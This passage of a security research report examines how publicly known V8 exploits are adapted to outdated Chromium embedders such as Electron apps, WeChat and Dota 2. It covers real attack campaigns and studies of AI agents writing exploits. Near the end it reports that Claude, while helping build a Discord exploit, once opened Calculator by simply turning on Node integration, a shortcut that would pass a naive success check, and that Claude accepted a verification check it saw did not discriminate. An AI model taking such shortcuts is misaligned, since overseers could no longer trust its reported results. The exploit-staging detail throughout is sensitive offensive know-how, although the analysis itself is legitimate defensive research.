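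Delivering an exploit is easier in products that open outside pages by design, such as WeChat with its built-in browser. Attacking a server that takes screenshots of submitted addresses, as in the PostHog case, may not require any user to click. Two products with the same old version of V8 can differ greatly in how easily a stranger can attack them.

### From a link to a command

An attacker can also enter an Electron app through a custom link. Many desktop apps register their own type of link with the operating system, so clicking one in a browser opens the app and passes text to it. In *Buzz to Boom*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to that text inside the app.

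They collected 589 open-source Electron apps whose code could handle such links. Their tool, Proton, uses an AI model to read an app's source code and trace how outside input could travel from one process to another. It then tests each step separately with many generated inputs before trying the complete attack on the app. The model flagged 116 apps, Proton produced a working test attack for 26, and human experts confirmed serious vulnerabilities in 23. In 22 of these, an attacker could run commands on the computer, and in the other, an attacker could write files of their choice. The process took about half an hour per app on average.

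Paperlib, a program for managing academic references, shows how the steps connect. The victim clicks a malicious link on a website and allows the browser to open Paperlib. The app's main process treats part of the link as a function name and calls that function. This makes a background process download text from the attacker's server and pass it to the window that displays references. The window renders the text as web content, so a script in it runs. Because Node integration is on, the script can start programs. Paperlib's developers have since fixed this.

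In Paperlib, safer Electron settings would have blocked the last step of the attack. That was unusual, because at least 13 of the 18 vulnerable apps that Yu and colleagues list could be attacked even with Node integration off and both context isolation and the renderer sandbox on. In many of these apps, the input reached a privileged process through the app's own messages. Some attacks needed only the text in the link, while others also needed a reply from the attacker's server or a file on the victim's computer.

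None of these vulnerabilities involves a V8 bug, so an app can have them even if its maker updates Chromium every week. The 23 cases can't be used to estimate how common such vulnerabilities are in Electron apps in general, because Yu and colleagues chose only open-source apps that accept custom links, not commercial programs such as Discord and Slack.

An outdated engine can make a less serious flaw of this kind dangerous. Yu and colleagues dismissed three of Proton's 26 results because the attacker could not go on to run commands or write files. In one of them, the attacker's JavaScript ran but had no access to the Node.js functions it needed. The attack ends there if the engine is up to date, but in an app with an old V8, running JavaScript may be all an attacker needs to start a known exploit.

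## How much work is it to move a public exploit to a particular older build?

Krishna and colleagues attacked several programs for their 2022 talk, including Element, a chat app that ran on Electron 13 and Chromium 91. One step needed a V8 exploit, and they chose a known bug, CVE-2021-37975. The team usually started from a public exploit, but according to Hacktron's write-up, using one is "not as easy as running it". The researcher who did this step knew nothing about attacking V8 before the project and learned the basics from a more experienced friend. The work took days with a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program's memory, and the hardest part was finding where this build kept one setting.

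### What can differ between two builds

Exploit developers usually target one build, meaning one compiled copy of the engine. An older build may not contain the bug, though some bugs are years old. GitHub's security researchers published a detailed analysis of CVE-2023-3420 for a V8 from 2023, and Cisco Talos found the same bug in WeChat's V8 from October 2020, which is 28 Chrome versions older. Even when both builds contain the bug, the code around it may have changed, so JavaScript that reaches the faulty line in one build may not reach it in the other.

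The compilers can also differ between builds. V8 has several, and it moves a function from the quickest to the most thorough as the function keeps running. A build that predates one of these compilers can't have that compiler's bugs. If the build does include the compiler, the exploit has to get the right function into it at the right moment. Lee and Brumley point out that the order of V8's optimisation steps affects whether an attacker can reach such a bug.

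Objects may also be laid out differently in memory. Pointer compression shortens the references between objects, which changes where each field begins, so an object forged for one layout is invalid in the other. Electron has had pointer compression since version 14, so Element, on version 13, did not have it, while another of the team's targets, on version 15, did.

Two products can have the same V8 version but different memory layouts, because pointer compression is a build option and is off in standard Node.js builds. V8's documentation also describes two ways of arranging the compressed memory, only one of which works with the V8 sandbox.

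The last stages of an exploit depend on the processor and operating system. Machine code for an ARM chip doesn't run on an x86 chip, and Windows, macOS and Linux each start programs differently.

Finally, an exploit can fail even on the build it was written for because the program's memory is in a different state. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) had AI agents write exploits for the Android kernel, the core of the phone's operating system. One exploit took full control of a test device when the agent ran it as a standalone program. When the agent packaged it as an ordinary app, the app's memory was arranged differently and the exploit no longer worked.

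### Which parts carry over

The logic of the middle stages carries over best. Theori's *A Deep Dive into V8 Sandbox Escape Technique Used in In-The-Wild Exploit* (2024) describes work on a V8 bug that attackers had already used. Once Theori's analysts could exploit the bug, they found it "not difficult" to get addrof and to read and write V8's heap, but the V8 sandbox was still an obstacle. Someone moving an exploit to another build can usually keep the logic that builds these primitives and correct the numbers in it, such as the distances between an object's fields.

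The beginning and end of an exploit depend more on the build. The beginning has to trigger one particular bug, often in one particular compiler, and the end has to get past whatever barriers the product has. For example, Krishna and colleagues' method of turning off context isolation needed different code for older versions of Electron, which stored the setting in a different place and also required changing a second value.

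Electron's maintainers blocked this way of finishing an attack in versions 15.5.5, 16.2.6 and 17.2.0 and in a test release of version 18, according to *CVE-2022-29247*, an entry in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. On later versions, an exploit that relies on this method fails at that point, even if the V8 bug is still there.

An exploit is easier to move if it works out addresses while it runs. Many don't, and the Element write-up attributes the instability of the exploit it describes to fixed offsets (distances in memory). Lee and Brumley's benchmark changes the state of memory between test runs to reject exploits that use fixed addresses.

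### Four grades of work

The work can range from no changes to writing a new exploit, depending on which of these differences apply.

| Work | Knowledge needed | Feedback needed | Is recall enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the exploit unchanged | Which bugs the build has | Whether the exploit worked | Yes |
| Re-measure build-specific values | What each value stands for | A view of the build's memory | Only together with a copy of the build and tools to inspect it |
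| Replace one stage with another known technique | What each stage passes to the next, and which techniques the build still allows | A separate test of each stage | It can supply the technique, but not the reason the old one failed |
| Develop a new exploit | How the faulty code works | All of the above, over many attempts | No |

No one seems to have counted how often V8 exploits work unchanged on other builds. The nearest figure is for Python web applications, which are a simpler target. *CrossPloit* (Nguyen-Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested exploits for known flaws on older versions that four vulnerability databases did not list as affected, and confirmed that 149 of these versions were vulnerable. The exploit worked unchanged on 22 of them (15 percent) and needed some adaptation for the other 127.

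The share is probably lower for complete V8 exploits, which contain more build-specific details than code that only triggers a bug, such as the demonstrations Ali and colleagues ran.

Re-measuring values took most of the time with Element. Nobody publishes these values for every build of every product, so a person or a model cannot recall them from memory. But anyone can download a desktop app, inspect that exact copy, and quickly check in a debugger whether a value is right. An attacker can inspect much less of a server. One AI-written exploit for PostHog worked in Jaiswal's lab but stalled in production, where one of these values was different.

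In Shehada and Qian's experiment, agents wrote 17 working exploits for Android's kernel, at a median cost of $321 each in model fees. The agents then moved each exploit to a later build on the same kernel branch and to a build on a neighbouring branch, and all 34 moves succeeded. The same-branch moves mostly involved updating fixed values and had a median cost of $11.59. Moves to a neighbouring branch often required replacing parts of the exploit and had a median cost of $32.51. A few moves were much more expensive, which raised the averages to about $65 and $183.

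The median cost of moving an exploit was therefore about 4 to 10 percent of the median cost of writing one. The saving may be smaller for V8. It may also be smaller for someone who has only a public exploit, because Shehada and Qian's agents began each move in the workspace where they had developed the original, with all their files. None of the moves within a branch was to an older build, the direction that matters for most embedders.

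To replace a stage, the attacker first has to find out which one failed. This is hard because very different mistakes can cause the same crash. Recall helps with the next step, because someone who remembers several ways past a barrier can try each of them. For example, Theori's analysts saw a social media post by someone who had used a different V8 bug to run a program. They then got past the V8 sandbox with a technique from an exploit that attackers had used.

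Recall is not enough when no known technique fits. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues describe a case in Django, a framework for building websites. The public exploit makes one of its text-processing routines extremely slow. It has no effect on Django 4.0 because the part of the routine it targets did not exist yet. A tester could easily conclude that this version is safe, but another part of the same routine has the same weakness. An input aimed at that part took more than seven seconds to process, compared with four milliseconds for a harmless one. To find this weakness, the researchers had to read the older code and understand why the public exploit worked.

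Cases like this were also the hardest for AI agents. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and agent software, and none solved more than 37.9 percent of the cases that needed a new route to the flaw. The best combination solved 84.5 percent of the cases involving a renamed or moved function. Some cases belong to both groups, so these figures don't isolate the difficulty of finding a new route.

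Both studies suggest that starting from a working exploit helps a great deal. When Nguyen-Huu and colleagues withheld the original exploit and the description of its required setup from one agent, its successes fell from 64 of 127 cases to 19, even though it still had the fix and the source code. Shehada and Qian's agents wrote their original exploits from published fixes. They triggered 38 bugs but turned only 17 of them into working exploits, whereas every later attempt to move a finished exploit succeeded. Selection explains part of that difference, because the agents only moved exploits for bugs they had already exploited.

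### Is an older build easier or harder?

An attacker who targets an old engine has more known bugs to choose from. Discord's desktop app contained Chromium 83 when Mohan Pedhapati (the Krishna of the 2022 talk) looked at it. In *RCE in Discord Desktop*, Pedhapati recalls that "quite a few" V8 bugs were available in Chromium's published patches. Another known bug in the old browser let the researchers get around a content security policy that had blocked their exploit from loading.

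Old builds also have fewer barriers, and some have features that make the last stage easier. Another of the team's targets, a live-streaming service's app, used Electron 11 with a feature that gives web pages access to objects in the privileged main process. After turning off context isolation, the researchers could use this feature to start a program without needing a mistake in the app's own message handling. Electron's maintainers later retired the feature.

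But a public exploit often targets an engine much newer than the one in the product, and the further back it has to be moved, the less likely that is to work. In a pilot study, Nguyen-Huu and colleagues succeeded in about 62 percent of attempts on the version just before the affected range and in 6 percent of attempts on the version ten back. The success rate fell partly because the oldest versions often didn't have the flaw. The researchers judged most versions more than five back to be unaffected.

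Old software can also be hard to run for testing. In the main study, the researchers could not test 34 of the 297 older versions because they were unable to rebuild the software those versions depended on. This is less of a problem with a desktop app, which comes with its own copy of the engine.

An attacker can use an older exploit instead of the latest one. A product with an engine from 2023 probably has several bugs that researchers wrote about in 2023, with exploits for nearly the same build. The work therefore depends more on how close the nearest public exploit is to the product's build than on the engine's age. Switching to a different bug, as Jaiswal did with PostHog, can also be quicker than moving an exploit.

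### What ElectroVolt's researchers needed

The 2022 talk is a useful baseline because the researchers did this work before AI models could help much. They successfully attacked 20 targets, including Notion, Mattermost and JupyterLab, but the V8 exploit was only one of their methods. They used it in four of the six attacks they presented in detail.

| Target | Electron version | V8 exploit used? | Result |
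|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Studio Code | Not given | No | Ran commands |
| Discord | 9 | Yes | Ran commands |
| Microsoft Teams | Below 15 | No | Read local files |
| Element | 13 | Yes | Ran commands |
| Undisclosed app | 15 | Yes | Opened a program |
| Live-streaming service | 11 | Yes | Ran commands |

The researchers used a V8 exploit in four apps, each built on a different major version of Electron. They could reuse their general approach, but the apps differed in object layout, in where Electron kept its settings, and in what the researchers could do once the exploit had worked.

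Pedhapati gives the fullest account of the effort in the Discord case. He had little experience with V8 exploits and asked a friend from hacking competitions for help. They wrote one for CVE-2021-21220, a known bug, and it worked after "a few trials and errors". He describes more trouble with the rest of the attack. He spent a few days looking for a way to inject a script into Discord's main page before giving up. He then needed help from two other researchers for the route through a video player described in the previous section. The window he opened for the exploit was sandboxed at first, and it took him some time to find that navigating the window to a different website removed the restriction.

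Element had its renderer sandbox on, so the researchers could not start a program directly from the V8 exploit. Instead, they used the exploit to give an embedded page access to functions that Element had reserved for its own interface. One of these functions opened downloaded files, and the researchers used it to run a program. Element's security notice, *High severity vulnerability in Element Desktop 1.9.6 and earlier* (2022), describes the exploit as complex and requiring some action by the user. The developers knew of no attacks that had used it.

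In both cases, someone with little V8 experience got an exploit working within days, with an expert to ask. Moving web exploits was faster in Nguyen-Huu and colleagues' pilot study, where people completed half of the successful moves within 17 minutes and about 90 percent within an hour. But days of work are still well within a small team's reach. The two accounts don't show how long the work would have taken without the expert, or how often the team failed with other apps.

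### The Cursor and Windsurf test

In October 2025 the security company OX Security announced that it had "weaponized" CVE-2025-7656, a known bug in V8's Maglev compiler, against Cursor and Windsurf, two AI code editors based on Visual Studio Code. According to its *Forked and Forgotten*, both editors included Chromium 132, and the test worked on their latest releases.

The test produced only a crash. A link made the editor open a web page in its built-in browser, and code on that page crashed the compiler. The company lists the crash as demonstrated and says the bug "enables" code execution and data theft, but it shows neither. On Lee and Brumley's ladder, triggering the bug comes before addrof, fakeobj or any other primitive.

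The company did establish that the editors had the bug. It ran the same code on an old version of Visual Studio Code, which crashed, and on the current version, which did not. The crash is therefore very unlikely to have come from something the editors' own developers added. But this tests only the easiest case of moving an exploit, which is running a trigger unchanged. It doesn't show how long someone would need to build primitives in these editors or get past the V8 sandbox, which Chromium 132 includes.

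OX Security reported the problem to both companies on 12 October 2025. Windsurf did not reply. Cursor replied that it considers "self-DOS" out of scope, meaning that it doesn't treat users crashing their own program as a security problem. That label doesn't fit the test well, because the link and the web page can come from a stranger. But OX Security's evidence supports only a crash, which can make a developer lose some unsaved work but is a much smaller problem than the theft of source code.

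OX Security also wrote that the editors had at least 94 "exploitable" vulnerabilities, but this is a count of published Chromium vulnerabilities, and the company had tested only one. Its earlier post, *The Curse of the Fork*, gave a count of at least 80 and added that a browser vulnerability might not apply directly to a desktop app. Some of the bugs on that list were more worrying than the one in the test, since attackers had already used them against Chrome. Two of these were in V8, and another let attackers escape Chrome's sandbox on Windows. Working exploits for them therefore existed somewhere, but OX Security did not try to move one to either editor. When Hacktron's researcher checked Cursor in April 2026, its Chromium was ten versions newer than the one in the test.

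## Have attackers used known exploits against outdated embedders?

Attackers have used publicly known Chromium bugs against the messenger WeChat, the video game Dota 2 and the browser on Samsung phones. Some copied code that security researchers had posted online. The public record contains no well-documented attack of this kind on an Electron desktop app, though researchers have broken into many such apps.

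### WeChat for Windows

On 12 April 2021, Chromium's developers published a fix for a V8 bug along with a test that triggered it. Someone turned the test into an exploit and posted it before the fix reached Chrome's users a day later, according to the security researcher iamelli0t. An exploit for a second Chromium bug appeared online the same week. That Friday, the Chinese security firm Qingteng announced that attackers were using the published code against WeChat users on Windows (Cimpanu, 2021, *Recent Chromium bug used to attack Chinese WeChat users*). The attackers sent them links, which WeChat opened in its own browser. Qingteng did not say which of the two exploits they used, and nobody has published the attackers' identity or the number of victims.

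Early reports did not settle whether the attackers had to escape the renderer sandbox. The Chinese security company Antiy tested one of the exploits on Chrome and Edge and found that it could not escape the sandbox by itself, but warned that attackers might combine it with other exploits that could. Researchers had told The Record that their exploit code would work without changes against any app whose makers had left the sandbox off.

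The best evidence comes from a direct examination of WeChat. *微信(Chrome)漏洞复现与简单分析小结*, published on the Chinese security blog 潇湘信安 (2021), describes how WeChat started its browser with the sandbox turned off, so attackers didn't need a sandbox escape. A single click on a link gave the sender control of the computer. Antiy's result was also correct, but it applied to Chrome and Edge.

Tencent, WeChat's maker, needed two updates to fix this. The first stopped the built-in browser from opening most outside websites but left the sandbox off. An attacker could still send a victim to a malicious page through a link in an article on WeChat. The second removed the setting that disabled the sandbox. When the blog post came out on 20 April, the app's automatic update offered only the first, so users had to download the second from WeChat's website.

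The blogger also tried the attack on an older copy of WeChat from Microsoft's app store. Its browser had no sandbox either, but the exploit failed, and the blogger couldn't tell whether this version lacked the bug or the test was faulty. The real attackers may have had similar failures that nobody recorded, but they still turned other people's code into working attacks within four days of the first public fix, years before AI models could have helped them.

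### MOONSHINE and the browsers inside phone apps

The attacks on WeChat for Windows used a single exploit while it was new, but the operators of the MOONSHINE exploit kit collected old ones. An exploit kit is a server program that identifies a visitor's browser and sends back a matching exploit.

Citizen Lab's *Missing Link* (2019) was the first public description of MOONSHINE, which attacked Android phones. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, was investigating WhatsApp messages sent to senior members of Tibetan organisations between November 2018 and May 2019. The senders posed as journalists, aid workers and tourists. Citizen Lab attributed the messages to a single operator, which it named Poison Carp. Most of the links in the messages led to an iPhone exploit, and four led to MOONSHINE.

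When someone opened a MOONSHINE link in an Android browser based on Chrome, the page tried to open it again in the browser inside the Facebook app. The server then used the browser's version number to choose among eight exploits. All eight were for known bugs, and four were clearly copies of working code that researchers had published. Poison Carp copied one of these four from the security firm Exodus Intelligence, which had written it to show that attackers could exploit a V8 bug after its fix appeared in the public source code but before Chrome's users received it.

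Facebook's app was useful to the attackers because many users had already allowed it to use the camera, the microphone and their contacts. The attackers hid the spyware among the app's own files, and it started whenever the user opened Facebook. It could use the app's permissions without taking over the whole phone, so the attackers did not need an exploit for Android itself.

In eight of the 15 attempts in November 2018, the target remembered clicking the link. None of these phones became infected, because their software was too new for the exploits. Most of the links were for iPhones, though, so these attempts are weak evidence of how well MOONSHINE worked. It is also unclear whether Facebook's app counts as an embedder here. Meta announced the app's own Chromium engine only in 2022, so in 2019 the app probably used the shared component that comes with Android.

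The later version of MOONSHINE did attack an embedder. *MOONSHINE Exploit Kit and DarkNimbus Backdoor Enabling Earth Minotaur’s Multi-Platform Attacks* (December 2024), by the security company Trend Micro, describes a server whose operators had left their tools and logs exposed. A group that Trend Micro calls Earth Minotaur had used the server to attack Tibetans and Uyghurs. Its members used messaging apps to send links disguised as government announcements, news about COVID-19 or videos of traditional music and dance. Some links drew visits from several countries at once, which suggests the attackers had posted them in group chats.

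The kit now contained code for nine Android apps and could also attack an engine Tencent had built from Chromium. Trend Micro saw it succeed only through WeChat, where the exploit replaced the app's browser component with a copy containing a surveillance program called DarkNimbus. DarkNimbus could read WeChat messages, track the phone's location and record calls.

Seven of the eight bugs in this version of MOONSHINE were already in the 2019 kit, and the eighth dated from 2020. Trend Micro nevertheless counted at least 55 MOONSHINE servers by 2024 and considered the kit still in use. Keeping an old exploit on a server takes almost no effort, and the exploit remains useful as long as some victims run an engine it works on.

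If a visitor's browser engine was too new for any of the exploits, MOONSHINE could display a page claiming that the app's engine was out of date and offering an upgrade. The download was actually an older engine with known bugs. Once the victim had installed it, the server attacked again, so the operators didn't have to adapt an exploit to the newer build.

### A newer bug in WeChat's Android browser

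The attack that Cisco Talos found in 2024 used a more recent bug. Google had fixed it in June 2023, but it remained in the 2020 engine of WeChat's Android browser. Talos saw an exploit for the bug in real use and informed Tencent on 30 April 2024. A month later, Tencent replied that it knew of the problem and was working on it, and it released a new version of the app on 14 June. The researchers' test phone did not install the update automatically.

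Talos did not name the attackers or any victims. Trend Micro believes the exploit is part of the MOONSHINE kit. If so, the kit's developers had kept adding to it, and the two companies were describing parts of the same operation. The attackers may have started from GitHub's published analysis of the bug, but someone still had to get an exploit working on WeChat's much older engine.

WeChat's browser has since improved. According to Cyber Security News, its engine was at version 130 when Chrome was at 136, and the browser ran web pages in a separate sandboxed process.

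### A game with V8 from 2018

*Dota 2 under attack* (Vojtěšek) describes how someone used a custom game mode to attack other players of Dota 2, an online game with about 15 million monthly players. Game modes are versions of the game that players write and publish on Steam, the store run by the game's maker, Valve. Each game mode includes JavaScript that runs on the computer of everyone who plays it. At the time, the game contained a copy of V8 built in December 2018 and ran it without a sandbox, so one V8 exploit was enough to take over a player's computer.

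The attacker chose a bug that others had already used as a zero-day. Google fixed it in October 2021, and its report on the bug became public in February 2022, according to STAR Labs' *The Hole New World* (2022). In March 2022, the attacker added an exploit to a game mode called "test addon plz ignore", whose description asked players not to download it.

No complete exploit was public yet, but the bug report contained a short piece of code that triggered the bug and damaged an object in a way an exploit could use. The author pasted this code into the game mode and wrote the rest of the exploit, which read and wrote memory and then used a well-known technique to run machine code. The file was full of debugging messages and abandoned attempts, which suggested to Vojtěšek that the work had taken considerable effort. He adds that even someone with a complete exploit would have needed some skill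 to make it work on such an old engine.

This is the clearest recorded example of an attacker assembling an exploit from a published trigger and standard techniques. The old engine made this easier because it had no V8 sandbox. But the attacker still had to test and correct the code many times, even though the hardest part, finding the bug and a way to trigger it, had already been done and published.

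Within ten days, the same author added about 20 lines of hidden code to three other game modes, which could download and run more JavaScript. The server that supplied it was offline by the time Vojtěšek looked, so outsiders don't know exactly what it sent. Valve said the attack affected fewer than 200 players. The author's aim is unclear. There was no obvious reason to hide the code if the author was only testing an idea, but an attacker who wanted many victims could have tried to take over one of the popular game modes, which update automatically.

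Valve replaced the engine on 12 January 2023, 15 months after Google's fix. The Hacker News (2023) reports that Valve did so after Vojtěšek's company, Avast, told it about the attack. Unlike WeChat's update, Valve's took effect immediately, because Dota 2 players must have the latest version to join an online game.

### Spyware vendors and second-hand exploits

An outdated embedder can also save money for attackers who can buy or develop new exploits. In December 2022, Google's Threat Analysis Group found a series of exploits aimed at Samsung's phone browser. *Spyware vendors use 0-days and n-days against popular platforms*, by group member Lecigne (2023), describes how the attackers sent single-use links by text message to phones in the United Arab Emirates. The exploits installed spyware that could collect data from chat apps and browsers. Lecigne suspects that a customer or partner of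 Variston, a commercial spyware vendor, was behind the attacks.

The latest version of Samsung's browser was built on Chromium 102, while Chrome was at version 108. The attackers got into the renderer with a V8 bug that was new at the time, so this part of the attack would have worked on Chrome too. But they escaped the renderer sandbox with a bug that Google had fixed in Chrome four months earlier. Samsung's engine also lacked some of Chrome's newer defences, and Lecigne writes that the attackers would have needed additional bugs to get past them. The old engine therefore made the attack easier, but public exploits alone would not have been enough.

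Exploits used by spyware vendors can later appear in other attackers' campaigns. Between November 2023 and July 2024, attackers repeatedly placed hidden code on two Mongolian government websites to attack their visitors. Google attributes the attacks with moderate confidence to APT29, a hacking group backed by the Russian government (Lecigne, 2024, *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits*). The exploits closely resembled ones that the spyware vendors Intellexa and NSO Group had used while the bugs were still zero-days. The iPhone exploit was nearly identical to Intellexa's.

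The Chrome attack, in July 2024, took more work. It started with a V8 bug that NSO had used in May. The attackers triggered the bug with code very similar to NSO's, but the rest of their exploit was designed differently. It worked on only three versions of Chrome, whereas NSO's had worked on 18. To get past the V8 sandbox, the attackers used a known technique that Google blocked in a later version. They then used a second known bug to escape the renderer sandbox. Google had released fixes for both bugs before the attack, so the exploit could work only against people who had not updated.

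Google doesn't know how the attackers got the exploits, which they could have bought, stolen or copied after seeing them in use. The case shows that well-equipped state groups consider known Chrome exploits worth using and adapting, but the targets were Chrome users who had delayed an update, not users of an embedder.

### BlueMoon

From late August 2026, several groups used the same new exploit kit against Chrome and other Chromium-based browsers on Windows. The email security company Proofpoint named the kit BlueMoon and traced its spread in a September report, *Once in a BlueMoon*. TA412, a group backed by the Chinese government, was the first to use it, on 28 August. Two more groups were using it by 2 September and a fourth by 3 September. Proofpoint suspects that two of the three later groups also have links to China, and believes all four are engaged in espionage.

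All four groups sent emails with links to pages that hosted the kit. TA412 wrote to American non-profits, mining companies and commodity traders, sometimes posing as students looking for internships. The second group sent business enquiries to American aerospace companies. The others targeted a manufacturer in Vietnam and organisations in Indonesia and Singapore. Each group repackaged the same exploits and delivered its own malware, so none of them needed to understand V8.

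The kit used a V8 bug, a V8 sandbox escape and a flaw in older versions of Windows. Chromium's developers published the fix for the V8 bug on 7 August, but the stable version of Chrome did not include it until 3 September. A fix for the sandbox escape was also public before it reached Chrome's users. Proofpoint thinks the kit's makers probably worked from these fixes. It also found signs, but no proof, that they used AI.

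BlueMoon is good evidence that a finished exploit can pass between groups within days, but weaker evidence about embedders. Proofpoint describes no attack on an Electron app or a messenger's built-in browser, and its account ends soon after the fix reached Chrome. The kit's makers also appear to have written new exploits for the two Chromium bugs rather than reused old ones.

The kit used the Windows flaw to escape the renderer sandbox, but this worked only on older Windows versions, and Proofpoint writes that this greatly reduced the number of possible victims. An app that runs without a renderer sandbox would not have required that step, so the two V8 exploits could have been enough even on an up-to-date version of Windows, provided that the app's engine contained both bugs and the attackers could get their code into it. Proofpoint expects more groups, including criminals, to adopt the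 kit. It is unknown whether any of them will use it against embedders.

### How common are these attacks?

The number of public cases is small, and most of them come with no count of victims.

| Embedder attacked | Suspected attacker | Time since Google's fix | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeChat for Windows, 2021 | Unknown | Days | Unknown |
| WeChat for Android, older bugs | Earth Minotaur | Unclear, newest bug from 2020 | Unknown |
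| WeChat for Android, 2023 bug | Unknown, possibly a MOONSHINE user | About 10 months when Talos reported it | Unknown |
| Dota 2, 2022 | Author of the game modes | 5 months | Fewer than 200 |
| Samsung's browser, 2022 | Customer or partner of Variston | 4 months for the sandbox escape | Unknown |

Three of the five rows are about WeChat, and two of those may belong to the same operation. The table therefore shows that attackers can exploit the lag, but not what share of outdated products they attack.

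Very few people seem to have tried publishing malicious game modes for Dota 2, although anyone could have, and the game had contained an engine with known bugs for years. After finding the first malicious game mode, Vojtěšek's team downloaded the JavaScript from every game mode on Steam, thousands in all, and searched it for similar code. They found only three more malicious game modes, all by the same author. They could have missed code that looked different, or game modes that their authors had already removed.

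Spyware also typically affects only a small number of people at a time, according to Google's *Buying Spying*, even though Google was tracking about 40 commercial spyware vendors in early 2024. The targets are often journalists, human rights workers or opposition politicians. Most users of an outdated messenger will never receive a spyware link, but a Tibetan activist may receive several in a week.

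### Why are there no public Electron cases?

WeChat for Windows comes closest to an Electron case. It was a desktop chat program with its own copy of Chromium, but Tencent built it with a different framework. Element's developers knew of no attacks using the flaw described in the previous section, and OX Security only ran its own test.

Part of the explanation may be that defenders don't see these attacks. MOONSHINE's links expire, after which the server sends every visitor to a harmless page. Before then, it sends an exploit only to an app and browser version that it can attack, so a researcher who opens the link on another device sees nothing unusual. Trend Micro learned as much as it did because the operators had failed to secure a server. In the Samsung case, each link worked only once, and in the Mongolian case, the attackers deleted Chrome's crash reports from the phones they broke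 into. Attackers this careful, with so few targets, could also have exploited Electron apps without anyone noticing.

Large campaigns would be much harder to hide. Companies often run security software on their desktop computers, and one of Qingteng's products detected the attacks on WeChat for Windows within days. BlueMoon's default version made Chrome start a command window and download a program, which Proofpoint lists as an obvious warning sign. The same behaviour from Slack or Discord would probably look just as suspicious. If criminals had been using V8 exploits against popular Electron apps on a large scale, some security company would very likely have reported it.

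Attackers' preferences therefore probably explain more of the gap, at least for large campaigns. WeChat's phone app opened links in its own engine, so an attacker could deliver an exploit with one message. An outsider attacking Discord first needed a separate flaw to get a script into the app. An attacker with a working Chrome exploit can avoid that extra work and reach people whichever chat program they use. Electron apps become more attractive to an attacker who has only old exploits, since these no longer work on an updated browser.

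### Cheaper ways in

Attackers who want a person's email or passwords often don't need an exploit. In May 2019, Poison Carp sent a member of the Tibetan Parliament a message with two links. One led to the MOONSHINE exploit kit. The other led to a fake email program called Energy Mail, which used Google's real permission page to request access to the recipient's Gmail account. If the recipient agreed, the attackers could read the mail without a password. This request worked on any phone, while the exploit worked only on certain browser versions.

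Disguised apps are another alternative to exploits. *BADBAZAAR and MOONSHINE* (2025), by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from five other countries, describes Android spyware that has the same name as the MOONSHINE exploit kit. Its operators hide it in apps that look legitimate and share them through Telegram and WhatsApp, so victims install it themselves. The agencies treat the spyware and the exploit kit as separate, although the two share some code. People with access to exploits may therefore also use methods that don't require them.

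The agencies also found a possible common supplier. Some servers connected with DarkNimbus displayed the name UPSEC, which the news service Intelligence Online has linked to a company in Sichuan. A common supplier would help explain why Trend Micro found signs of several groups using MOONSHINE. These groups may have bought a product that includes exploits for old engines, in which case they wouldn't need the skill to write or adapt one.

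Attackers who successfully use an exploit often use it to steal logins. The attackers in Mongolia took saved passwords and cookies, the files that keep a user signed in to a website. TA412 used BlueMoon to install a fake Google Gemini browser extension that recorded keystrokes and copied cookies. Phishing can sometimes get the same access with much less effort, so fewer attackers have a reason to exploit V8.

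An exploit is more useful when the target would refuse to install an app or grant access to an account, or when the attacker wants something available only from the device, such as calls and private messages. The attacks on WeChat users fit this description. Desktop chat programs also hold private messages, so the lack of public cases is little reassurance against a determined attacker with a specific target.

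## What happened when AI agents were given outdated V8 builds?

The attackers behind MOONSHINE and the Dota 2 game modes used exploits that people had written. In three experiments in 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron had AI agents write exploits. An agent is a model that can run programs and use the results to choose its next step. In April, an agent wrote an exploit for the version of Chromium in Discord. In May, another helped a researcher break into PostHog's servers, and in July, a third attacked a recent version of Chrome.

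Hacktron sells AI-based code reviews and security tests, so it benefits when readers find such results alarming. It has also announced a partnership with OpenAI, whose model did best in July. But it published technical accounts that other specialists can check, and PostHog has confirmed the attack on its servers. There is much less evidence for the company's predictions.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and Chrome 138

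Mohan Pedhapati, the researcher in April, had already broken into Discord with a V8 exploit for the 2022 talk. He chose Discord again because its main window had no renderer sandbox, so two bugs would be enough. He used Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic sold to the general public.

He split the job across many sessions, saved the progress between them and fed debugger output back to Claude. By his account in Hacktron's post, he never used the debugger himself and taught Claude nothing about V8 or exploits. He typed messages, ended sessions that kept repeating themselves without progress and steered Claude towards better targets.

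Claude first had to read Google's fixes for the vulnerabilities patched between Chrome 138 and 147, then pick a bug that looked easy to exploit. This step used most of the tokens, the units of text by which AI companies measure and charge for use. Over 22 sessions, Claude tried 27 approaches that failed. It could not exploit one bug that Pedhapati knew how to exploit, and neither of them could exploit another that attackers had already used against Chrome. Eventually he assigned Claude CVE-2026-5873 instead of letting it choose. Claude's exploration had convinced him that this bug could be exploited, but Claude had not recognised it as the easier option.

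The bug had no public exploit. Claude worked from the fix and, after struggling for a day, could read and write V8 heap memory that it should not have been able to reach. The next stage came much closer to reusing existing work. Pedhapati took a disclosed V8 sandbox escape from Chromium's bug tracker and told Claude to connect it to the first bug. V8's developers had fixed this escape in two steps, in September and October 2025, and Chrome 138 predates both.

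After four days, the complete chain opened the Calculator app, a standard harmless way to show that an exploit can start a program. The whole experiment took a week and used 1,765 requests to the models and 2.33 billion tokens, at a cost of $2,283. Pedhapati also spent about 20 hours on it, which he valued at $4,000, more than the model fees.

Pedhapati spent most of those hours getting Claude unstuck. It guessed how memory was laid out instead of measuring it. In long conversations it lost track of what it had tried and repeated approaches that had already failed. When it got stuck on something Pedhapati didn't understand either, he had to learn that part of V8 before he could help, which he found one of the slowest parts of the work.

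At one point Claude opened Calculator by turning on Node integration, which made an exploit unnecessary. Someone who checked only whether Calculator opened would have counted this as a success. In its technical write-up of the finished exploit, while explaining how the exploit checks that the bug is active, Claude notices that the check seems to give the same answer whether or not it is. It then relies on the fact that the later steps worked.

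Tests without human help give some idea of how much those 20 hours mattered. Anthropic had Opus 4.6 try several hundred times to turn flaws in Firefox into exploits, which cost about $4,000. It succeeded twice, and both exploits worked only in a test environment with some of the browser's defences removed. Firefox has a different engine, so the success rate doesn't carry over to V8, but such a low rate makes it very unlikely that Claude would have finished Pedhapati's task alone. A newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

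### What the test showed about Discord

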